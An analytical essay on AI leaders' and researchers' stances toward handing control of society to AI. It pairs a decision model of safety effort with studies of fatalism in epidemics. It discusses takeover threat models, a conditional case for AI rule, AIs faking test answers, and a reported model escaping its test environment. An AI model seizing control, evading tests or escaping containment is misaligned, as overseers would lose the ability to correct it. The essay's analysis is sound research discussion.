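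Zvi otherwise found the November post consistent with what Amodei has said in public for years, though he adds that readers are free to believe Amodei has been lying the whole time. Amodei answers that he has defended many unpopular views and would defend this one too if he held it. That is some evidence that he doesn't hold it, but the head of a newly listed company would have unusually strong reasons to keep quiet about wanting AI to govern.

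### Ball's silent consensus

Ball explains how humans could lose authority without any AI rebelling or anyone wanting it to happen. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people who use AI themselves. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand management to the AI, and competitors then have to do the same. Each decision to delegate may be sensible, but once enough companies have made it, the economy may serve machines as much as people, and political power could shift the same way.

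Amodei is right that tasks differ from governance, but delegating many tasks could add up to a loss of control. Suppose ministers still sign every law, but AI systems draft the laws, predict their effects and run the companies that have to obey them. The ministers would formally govern without being able to judge what they were signing. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has a similar fear that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Amodei recognises the danger when AI builds AI, which is one reason he wants meaningful human supervision of that work.

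Ball says that some of the people who put the silent consensus into words think it describes a good future, while others are "resigned to its inevitability". The first group are endorsers and the second are fatalists. He denies that the consensus is a secret plan or that everyone involved approves of it. He says they share a belief that the loss of human primacy is inevitable, or at least that it is very hard to imagine a future with superintelligent machines in which humans keep it. The weaker version of this belief includes people who aren't fatalists, because someone can find such a future very hard to imagine and still think it possible.

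He told Mills that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." But he gave no count, and he treated most people's silence about the consensus as a sign that it exists. Silence is poor evidence, because someone who says nothing about handover may oppose it or may never have thought about it.

Ball himself opposes the consensus. He says humans deserve primacy because they built civilisation and have lives that can go better or worse. He also says a citizen doesn't lose his standing just because his neighbour has better judgement. This is very close to Amodei's argument against autocracy, since both men deny that superior judgement gives anyone a right to rule.

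The essay carries a disclaimer that the views are Ball's own and not necessarily OpenAI's. But he works for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and Mills's report links to a version on OpenAI's website. His job matters when he tells a reporter what other people believe, because we have to take his word for it. It doesn't weaken his argument about companies, which we can assess for ourselves.

### Alexander's conditions

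The fullest case for handover in this period came from outside the companies, in an essay by Scott Alexander that sets out several versions of it. Teslo thinks he favours the fifth, which he calls "God". In the passage she quotes, he supposes that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. He would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", and asks why people shouldn't tell it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

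Alexander endorses a loss of human control here, but only conditionally. He isn't predicting that anyone will meet his conditions, which would rule out handing power to an AI whose values remained in doubt. By "rather", he might mean that he prefers such a handover to continued human control, or only to the other versions of handover he describes. His rhetorical question suggests the first meaning, which would be a stronger endorsement, but Teslo's quotation omits some text just before the question.

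Teslo objects that it isn't clear how people could ever determine that such an AI was benevolent. The same problem arises with Tegmark's robotic children, who might only be pretending to share their parents' values. Alexander could reply that if people couldn't tell, his conditions wouldn't be met and people should keep control. But a company under pressure from competitors might decide too easily that the conditions had been met, and the phrase "our own satisfaction" leaves unclear whose satisfaction counts.

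A fully aligned AI might give the power back. If "aligned" means trying to do what people want, and most people want to govern themselves, then it should. It would keep the power only if "aligned" meant pursuing what is good for people, regardless of what they want.

Alexander sets conditions on how good the AI must be, while Amodei objects on grounds of consent. To someone with Amodei's view, a perfect examination result wouldn't give an AI the right to rule, just as brilliance doesn't give an economist the right to appoint herself president.

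### Altman's and Wang's objections

Altman's best-known contribution was to say that curing cancer in exchange for people having to "lose all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch". This could mean that the bargain is bad, or only that customers won't like it. Soha's *Cha đẻ ChatGPT vừa giải thích tại sao mọi người lại ghét*, a Vietnamese report that places the remark at a summit run by the news company Semafor, supports the first reading. It reports that Altman said he would refuse such a bargain himself and that the public was right to be frightened of it.

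He explained his reasons in a podcast interview reported in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, warning that people might cede control of the future "intentionally or accidentally" to far more capable systems and be unable to recover it. Unlike a bad government, which can fall at the next election, a handover might be permanent. His other great fear was that one person, company or country would become too powerful, and he said it was better to have several competing AI efforts.

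These fears conflict, because in Ball's account competition drives companies to delegate. Altman seems to recognise this. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he said at DealBook that companies trying to prevent a handover would have to take competitive pressure into account. He also said it would be "very bad" if they treated the next four years like the last four. He thinks different behaviour could prevent a handover, so he isn't a fatalist.

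Wang says in a much shorter sentence that people should "not be okay with" a handover, so he rejects both approval and resignation. He was reflecting on the approach of superintelligence after an Anthropic breakthrough in mathematics, but he doesn't say in that sentence how likely he thinks a handover is or what he would give up to prevent it.

### Slogans and votes

Amodei accused unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeat phrases such as "human control and agency" or "AI should be just a tool" without making different products or facing the hard questions behind them. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman sided with him against the slogans, although Suleyman runs a rival business, Microsoft AI.

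A statement by Altman himself gives the charge some support. *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a February interview in which he said that he ultimately wanted to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI, and that he "should be the most willing to do that". Handing over a company isn't the same as handing over a society, and an AI chief executive could still be subject to human laws. But Ball's account of lost primacy begins with companies run by AI. Ball also criticises people who defend human control by calling AI a mere tool, because he thinks they are denying what it can do.

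Commercial motives are easy to find too. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they fear it is adding to a public backlash. On the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, Altman said he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. None of this shows Altman is insincere, since a person can sincerely hold an opinion that helps his business.

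OpenAI may also have more than slogans. The company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work and invited outside researchers to evaluate its models. These measures make AI safer but do not settle who decides what it is for. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has made a more specific proposal. As Zvi summarises it, people would use aligned AIs to monitor other AIs and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks this would require a limit on the pace of progress, and Zvi says he has no good way to set one.

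Anthropic does little better on Amodei's test. He wants limits on AI building AI, and the company says it doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Yet according to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in its filing for the stock market listing that each new Claude "directly accelerates development of the next", and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Both statements can be true if people supervise the faster development, but they would give an investor and a worried citizen different impressions of the company. Amodei says that his company and its rivals sell similar products and face similar trade-offs.

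His critics complain instead that he calls for democratic control of a technology nobody voted to build. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build machines that can replace human labour at all. When companies consult the public, as Anthropic did when about 1,000 Americans helped revise the principles that guide Claude, they ask how to adjust the machine and then decide for themselves what to do with the answers.

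The essay's strongest evidence concerns timing. In September, CBS asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He first said he would hand it to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a company could. He then said he didn't know about handing it over but favoured some kind of joint oversight, which would take years to arrange. He has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If both estimates are right, the technology will exist before the institutions meant to govern it.

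Amodei could reply that if Anthropic stopped, less careful companies would build the same technology, and that he has publicly called for slowing frontier AI development. That might justify continuing, but it wouldn't make the decision democratic. The complaint applies equally to Altman and Wang, whose companies haven't held a vote either. It is also about who chose to build AI, and a person can make that choice without the public's consent and still sincerely want humans to govern afterwards.

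### Named people and unnamed staff

The table classifies the public positions of the people who took part.

| Person | Will handover happen? | Is it good? | Should AI do whole tasks? | Stance on handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Treats it as a choice | No, even if AI governed better | Often, with limits | None of the three; opposed |
| Ball | Rejects the sense of inevitability | No | Warns about the combined effect | None of the three; opposed |
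| Alexander | Not stated | Yes, if people are satisfied that the AI is fully aligned | Not stated | Conditional endorsement |
| Altman | Possible, but preventable | No | Yes, even running OpenAI | None of the three; opposed |
| Wang | Not stated | No | Not stated | Opposed; not enough to say more |

We can't add a row for Anthropic's employees because Mills gives no numbers. Mills calls the view common but attributes the consensus to "some employees". In a hypothetical company of 4,000, a reporter could find a dozen employees who favour handover whether 200 or 2,000 held that view, especially if the people most alarmed by it were the most willing to talk.

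The employees we can name don't all hold the same position. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed the silent consensus, according to Zvi. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote in September, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" It's unclear whether his "we" includes his colleagues, but he was warning about extinction, not recommending handover.

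Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays another Axios report, which is based on more than two dozen sources. According to that report, researchers and executives at both companies disagree about whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Some researchers want to pause training, so they are unlikely to be fatalists.

Mills's sources may still be right that many people at Anthropic expect a handover, and Amodei's denial is not evidence that the sources are wrong. But "common" could cover engineers who look forward to a handover, others who dread it, and others who only want Claude to finish a piece of software without help.

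## How does each stance change the case for safety work?

An engineer who dreads a handover to AI but thinks nobody can stop it may decline to campaign for AI safety. A colleague who doesn't care whether people or machines run the world may also decline. Their refusals would look the same, but the two would respond to different arguments, and a simple model shows why.

### A model of preventive effort

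The model is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any survey or forecast. Suppose someone is deciding whether to put some effort into preventing replacement, by campaigning, donating or changing jobs. To that person, the effort is worth:

*w* × *d* × (*H* − *R*) − *c*

Here *H* and *R* are the values the person places on the human future and the replacement future, and *w* is the weight they give to the difference compared with their everyday concerns. The effort cuts the probability of replacement by *d* and costs *c*.

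Let *H* be 100 and *c* be 0.05 for everyone. A concerned person gives the matter full weight, sees no value in the replacement future and thinks her effort would cut its probability by a tenth of a percentage point. The effort is worth 1 × 0.001 × (100 − 0) − 0.05 = +0.05 to her, so she makes it. The table compares her with three other people, and the last column shows what happens if evidence persuades all four that *d* is 0.002.

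| Person | *w* | *d* | *R* | Value of effort | Value if *d* is 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 1 | 0.001 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Fatalist | 1 | 0.00001 | 0 | −0.049 | +0.15 |
| Indifferent | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | −0.049 | −0.048 |
| Endorser | 1 | 0.001 | 120 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

The fatalist expects his effort to achieve a hundredth of what the concerned person expects, and the indifferent person cares a hundredth as much about the outcome, so they get the same result. Neither campaigns at first. Evidence that prevention works persuades the fatalist to campaign but barely affects the indifferent person. It makes the endorser more reluctant, because effective prevention is more likely to deprive her of the future she prefers.

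The fatalist breaks even when *d* is 0.0005, so he should join in once he thinks the concerned person is about as likely as not to be right about *d*. The indifferent person would break even only if his effort cut the probability of replacement by five percentage points, which few people could achieve. Someone who is indifferent because she ranks the two futures equally would never break even, because her *H* − *R* is zero and she would lose 0.05 however well the effort worked.

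Disbelief gives the same result as fatalism. A person who puts the chance of replacement at one in 100,000 can't put *d* above 0.00001, so he gets −0.049 as well.

The endorser wouldn't necessarily work against safety. Suppose she could raise the probability of replacement by the same 0.001, with the same 0.05 subtracted for her effort. Trying would be worth 0.001 × 20 − 0.05 = −0.03, so she would stay at home too. She would try to bring replacement about only if the amount subtracted fell below 0.02 or she had more influence.

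### Making replacement go better

Safety work also includes efforts to improve the outcome if replacement comes. If *p* is the probability of replacement and *g* is how much the work would improve the outcome, the work is worth *w* × *p* × *g* − *c*. For a fatalist with *p* = 0.99 and *g* = 0.1, that is 1 × 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.05 = +0.049. He would refuse to campaign for a treaty but would help make an AI takeover less terrible.

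The AI company employee whom Teslo quoted fears extinction more than a loss of control, so he might value extinction at 0 and survival under AI rule at 40. Work that raised the chance of survival by a quarter of a percentage point would then have a *g* of 0.0025 × 40 = 0.1. Even if he were certain that people would lose control, he would still have good reason to support safety work.

A fatalist can have more reason to do this work than someone who is merely worried. With the same *g* and *c*, the work breaks even when *p* is 0.5. For a campaigner who puts the chance of replacement at 10%, improving the outcome has a net value of −0.04, so she should stick to prevention. But a fatalist who also thinks nobody can affect the outcome, so that *g* is near zero, has no reason to do any safety work.

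Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) describes research of this kind as backup plans for a world where misaligned AI seizes power or could do so. Developers might be able to influence some of the AI's traits even if they couldn't make it obedient. One proposal is to avoid creating AIs with spiteful preferences, meaning a desire to frustrate what others want. Such preferences might be more likely in AIs trained only on zero-sum games. Another proposal is to make AIs care about humans enough to leave them a small utopia. Even slight concern might be enough, because the solar system is a negligible fraction of the resources an AI could reach.

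To find out which traits are easy to influence, researchers would vary a language model's training data, training method and prompts, and observe how its behaviour changed. It would be hard to know whether a trait would survive after people had lost control, because no test can reproduce that situation. Developers could also train several models under different conditions and release the one that did best on tests for the traits they wanted. Forethought calls this a "hail-mary effort", partly because a model might work out what the tests were for and fake the right answers.

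The same article ranks all these schemes well below successfully building AI that is aligned and accepts correction. Its companion piece, *Project ideas for making transformative AI go well*, notes that some of the projects would be especially valuable if misaligned AI were inevitable. Someone can therefore work on backup plans without being a fatalist.

Backup plans could also make replacement more likely, if people who expected a kinder successor tried less hard to stay in charge. Suppose work with a *g* of 0.1 also raised the probability of replacement by 0.001. For someone who puts *p* at 0.99 but values only the human future, the increase would be a loss of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, slightly more than the gain from the work. An endorser with *R* = 120 would count the same increase as a gain of 0.02. The fatalist would ignore it, since he doesn't think the probability can change. These three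 people could share a research agenda for years and then disagree when someone proposed a workable treaty to prevent replacement.

### What a conditional endorser should want

A conditional endorser's value for *R* depends on what the AI successors would be like. Suppose she values a future run by conscious AIs at 120 and one run by unconscious AIs at 0. If *s* is the chance that the successors would be conscious, she should set *R* at 120 × *s*.

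If *s* is 25%, *R* is 30 and preventive effort is worth 0.001 × 70 − 0.05 = +0.02 to her, so she should campaign alongside the concerned person. Once *s* passes about 42%, the effort is no longer worthwhile, although she would still rather humans continued. She prefers replacement only if *s* is above about 83%. Two people with the same values could therefore take opposite sides because they disagree about machine consciousness.

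She also has a strong reason to improve the outcome. Raising *s* by a tenth of a percentage point adds 0.12 to *R*. That work is worth +0.069 to her if *p* is 0.99, while an unconditional endorser gains nothing from it.

For her, the best option would be to find out whether the AIs are conscious before deciding. Suppose *s* is 50%. Going ahead with replacement is then worth 60 on average, and keeping humans in charge is worth 100. With a reliable test, people could hand over to conscious AIs and reject the others, which would be worth 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 100 = 110. That is 50 points better than going ahead without testing, while ruling out replacement for ever is only 40 points better. She therefore has a good reason to support a pause in AI development, provided that the pause can end and researchers use it to develop the test.

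No such test exists, and consciousness is only one of the qualities people ask for. Forethought describes Paul Christiano's idea for testing cooperation. People would simulate AIs that, like us, had to decide whether to hand power to an alien mind they had designed. If the AIs empowered a mind that had acted cooperatively, the Golden Rule might be a reason to empower them in turn. The article calls the idea "incredibly complicated", and an AI that suspected it was in a simulation could behave generously only until the test ended.

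The subjective experience that would make an AI successor valuable to a conditional endorser might also make it more dangerous to people alive now. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that 59% of the public surveyed agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, while 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Neither group reached a consensus on whether such systems would behave more morally towards humanity. These are opinions about machines that may not exist, so they don't establish what would happen, but they are a reason for a conditional endorser to consider the safety of living people separately from the value of their successors.

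### Fatalism during an epidemic

According to the model, people who think precautions achieve little will take fewer of them, even if they are terrified. Economists have looked for this effect among people facing infectious diseases. A frightening fact about a disease can make people fatalistic if it also implies that it's too late to avoid catching it.

Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, ran an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned people to see the upper end of experts' estimates of how infectious the virus was, the lower end, or, in a control group, neither. They then measured how willing people were to keep their distance from others. Raising people's estimates of infectiousness made them less willing to do so.

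Since each participant saw a randomly chosen estimate, the groups should have differed only in what they read. To conclude that beliefs about infectiousness caused the change, we also have to assume that the estimates affected people only through those beliefs. For instance, a very high estimate might have made some participants distrust the experts and ignore their advice.

The participants reported what they were willing to do, and nobody checked whether they did it. The experiment ran from 26 to 29 March 2020, early in the pandemic, when people had little experience of distancing. Akesson (2020), in *Beliefs and behaviors about COVID-19*, registered the trial on 27 April, a month after it ended, so the registration can't rule out that the researchers chose their analysis after seeing the results.

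*Fatalism in the context of COVID-19* (Jimenez, Restar and colleagues, 2020) found a related correlation. People who saw the virus as a death sentence were more reluctant to take recommended precautions. The study was not an experiment, so it can't rule out that people who disliked the precautions adopted the belief to justify avoiding them.

### HIV in Malawi

The economist Jason Kerwin tested how fatalism affects behaviour rather than intentions. In a post for the World Bank, he writes that he was drawn to the subject because people in Malawi used condoms in only 12% of sex acts, even though more than one in ten had HIV and many were frightened of it. He suspected that some were so frightened that they had given up.

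His reasoning starts from the chance of catching HIV after *n* exposures, each of which carries a risk *x*:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ

A man who has had five exposures to a virus, and thinks each carries a 50% risk, must put the chance that he is already infected at about 97%. One more exposure would add only 1.6 percentage points. If he learns that the risk is 10%, the chance that he is already infected falls to 41%, but one more exposure would now add 5.9 points. He therefore has more to gain from being careful after learning that the virus is less contagious than he thought, which in the model of preventive effort means that his *d* has risen.

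The reversal begins when *x* exceeds 1 − e^(−1/*n*), which is 63% for one exposure and 22% for four. Below that level, people should respond to a higher risk by taking more care. Exposures that a person expects but can't avoid, such as those from a broken condom or a partner who won't accept a refusal, count as well.

Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, reports a 2012 experiment in 70 randomly chosen villages in southern Malawi. Interviewers surveyed 1,503 sexually active adults and reached 1,292 of them again one to four months later. In half the villages, they ended the first interview by explaining that when one partner in a couple has HIV and the couple regularly has unprotected sex, about 10% of uninfected partners catch it each year, or roughly one infection per thousand sex acts. The median participant had overstated the risk per act by a factor of nearly a thousand.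 Malawian schools may have contributed to this, because the secondary-school textbook that covers HIV mentions the transmission rate only through the story of a young woman infected the first time she had sex.

The information cut people's estimates of the risk, both per act and per year, by nearly 40 percentage points. On average, they then had 11% more sex, as we would expect of people who now thought it safer. But among the tenth of participants who had been most afraid, sexual activity fell by 49%. This group was also 25 percentage points more likely than similar people in the other villages to report having taken an HIV test since the first interview. People learn little from a test if they are sure that they are infected or soon will be, so the increase in testing looks like a sign that this group had regained hope.

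The top tenth contained only 112 people. Their average fell from 1.72 sex acts a week to 0.93 in the informed villages and rose from 1.91 to 2.59 in the others. Nearly half the change in the gap between the groups therefore came from the rise among people who had received no information. Kerwin considers this rise consistent with fatalism, but in so small a group it might be partly chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since an effect this large would appear by chance only about one time in a thousand, and the fall in the informed villages was statistically significant by itself.

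Kerwin randomly assigned the information but couldn't do the same for fear. The most frightened people were older and had been sexually active for longer, so something other than fear might explain how they reacted. The result held after he adjusted for many such differences. It was also stronger among people who had been more sexually active before the experiment, as the theory predicts, because they had more past exposures to worry about.

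Other evidence on the mechanism is weaker. In an earlier version of the paper, Kerwin (2018) reported that fatalism was more pronounced among people who thought they might already have HIV, but in the 2022 version the difference between them and the rest could easily be due to chance. The reversal also appeared only above a perceived risk of 80%, a much higher threshold than the formula implies for sexually active adults. Kerwin suggests that people may think infection is certain after some number of exposures, rather than calculating at all.

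He notes a difference between his results and those of Akesson and colleagues. If his theory of fatalism is right, frightening news should make people with low fears more careful and people with high fears less careful. The COVID-19 experiment didn't show this split. Its average result could still reflect fatalism, but the HIV experiment supports the theory better.

### From disease to AI

The same arithmetic applies to AI if several developers could each cause a disaster. Suppose ten companies are building superintelligence and each has an independent 50% chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control is 99.9%, and persuading one company to stop would reduce it only to 99.8%. If each company's chance were 5%, the chance that at least one loses control would be about 40%, and persuading one to stop would cut it by about three percentage points. A campaigner who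 wants employees to press their own company to stop may therefore weaken her case by giving them the higher estimate of risk.

By contrast, a treaty that stopped all ten companies would be more valuable in the first case, because it would cut the risk from 99.9% to zero rather than from 40% to zero. Governments can still prevent launches that haven't happened, whereas a villager in Malawi can't undo his past exposures. For AI, this kind of fatalism applies mainly to people who think about one company or one career at a time.

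Kerwin could also correct people's beliefs with a measured rate of transmission, and nobody has a comparable measurement for loss of control to AI. The villagers had overestimated the rate so much that their situation looked hopeless, and learning the truth encouraged them. A fatalist about AI may also be wrong, but if he is right, accurate information will confirm his fatalism. His prediction could also come true because people believe it, if companies race out of distrust.

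*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, so the disease studies don't show that frightening people usually backfires. Only one of the reviewed studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people took a tetanus vaccine. Vaccination is also a favourable case for fear, because the listener can remove most of the danger with a short visit to a clinic, while no individual can do anything comparable about superintelligence.

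*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises a theory that psychologists use to explain the difference. People who feel threatened deal with the danger if they believe they can do something effective. If they feel helpless, they deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the message, rejecting it or making light of the threat. A frightened person who sees no way out may therefore seem indifferent. A credible plan should interest that person but bore someone who truly doesn't care.

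### Which arguments can move each stance

To change a fatalist's mind about prevention, we have to show that people can make a difference, for example by explaining how inspectors would find a secret data centre. Describing the horrors of extinction won't help, because he already takes them fully seriously. If he still thinks prevention is impossible, he may accept that work on the outcome is worthwhile.

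People can expect advanced AI to arrive without being fatalists. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, most Americans wanted strong regulation, even though very few thought developers would never build expert-level AI and half thought they would build it with minimal safeguards.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) offers some evidence that beliefs about effectiveness matter. People who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support regulation, which the paper interprets as a sign that they believed governments could do it effectively. People who saw greater risks were also more likely to support slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. The survey can't establish causation, since people may come to trust the regulator because they already want regulation. The model multiplies the danger by the effectiveness of the effort, so a further test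 would be whether fear increases support most among people who trust the government.

Someone who disbelieves the forecast needs evidence for it, but a new forecast may not be enough. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, an article from UC Merced, describes an experiment in which 2,440 American adults read about AI development, with timelines of different lengths. Shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation but had no meaningful effect on when they expected job losses or whether they supported retraining and a universal basic income. The experiment was about work rather than AI replacing humanity, but it suggests that one article about the speed of progress won't persuade many disbelievers to start campaigning.

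It's harder to find an argument that would persuade an indifferent person. Making the matter personal may win over people who have never considered it, like the nurse in the pollster's example. But if someone has thought about it and still doesn't care, more information about AI probably won't raise her *w*.

She might still support safety work for other reasons. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious asked groups of conservative and liberal men and women to react to messages about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems, including jobs, privacy and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finally discussing future catastrophes. Engagious says this order worked with both sexes and both ideologies.

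In the model, this adds a benefit that doesn't depend on replacement. If a safety law would also protect an indifferent woman's children from harmful chatbots, and she values that at 0.06, her total rises from −0.049 to +0.011. She now votes for the law, though she cares no more about humanity's distant future than before. She may lose interest if the government protects children in some other way. The groups showed how people reacted to a message in a room, and Engagious didn't select participants for indifference, so we can't tell how many indifferent people the message would win over.

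An endorser won't respond to evidence that prevention works or that replacement is near. Persuading her requires lowering *R*, for instance by showing that a powerful successor might have no experiences or might spend the galaxy's resources on something pointless. In the illustration, convincing her that *R* is 90 instead of 120 would make her prefer the human future, but she would campaign only if *R* fell below 50. Someone who wants her help would do better to ask for work on the successor's quality, which she may already value. If she objects to human control because it treats conscious machines unjustly, promising them decent treatment might also raise *H*.

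### The same stance, different conduct

We couldn't predict what people would do about AI from their stances alone, because the model's other numbers depend on their circumstances. A concerned engineer who would lose a well-paid job by campaigning might put *c* at 1 rather than 0.05. Her effort would then be worth −0.9, and she would keep quiet despite caring as much as ever. A laboratory could also pay an indifferent man to do excellent safety research. If we inferred their stances from their behaviour, we would misclassify both.

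Competition can make the same person behave in opposite ways. If the head of an AI company stops alone, *c* is high and *d* is tiny, but a treaty that also binds her rivals would lower *c* and raise *d*. She could reasonably race this year and obey the treaty next year without changing her views.

Holding office matters because it changes how much a person can do. Suppose a minister could cut the probability of replacement by ten percentage points by supporting a bill. Even if he is as indifferent as the man in the table, the effort is worth 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 − 0.05 = +0.05 to him, the same as it is worth to the concerned private citizen. A minister who endorses replacement, with *R* at 120, would gain 1.95 by defeating the same bill. An endorser with no power can go her whole life without her opinion affecting anyone, so it is more urgent to establish what ministers and chief executives want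 than what private citizens want.

People can also adopt a stance to justify what they have already done. An engineer may accept a job for the money and afterwards tell friends that nobody can stop AI. His fatalism would then be an excuse, and if new evidence about treaties undermined it, he might find another. A company can do the same. If its executives say that no law could slow AI down while they pay lobbyists to defeat one, they evidently expect the law to have some effect.

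The experiment in Malawi suggests how to tell an excuse from a belief. The most frightened villagers could have used their fatalism as an excuse for doing what they enjoyed, but many of them apparently changed their behaviour when they learned that they weren't doomed. We could try something similar with AI engineers who call themselves fatalists, by showing them a credible plan for verifying a pause and asking them to sign a public letter supporting it. Those who signed would probably have been sincere about their fatalism. Those who objected that a pause would delay new medicines might also be sincere, since people often have more than one reason for what they do, but we would know that they had a reason for not stopping AI besides thinking it impossible.
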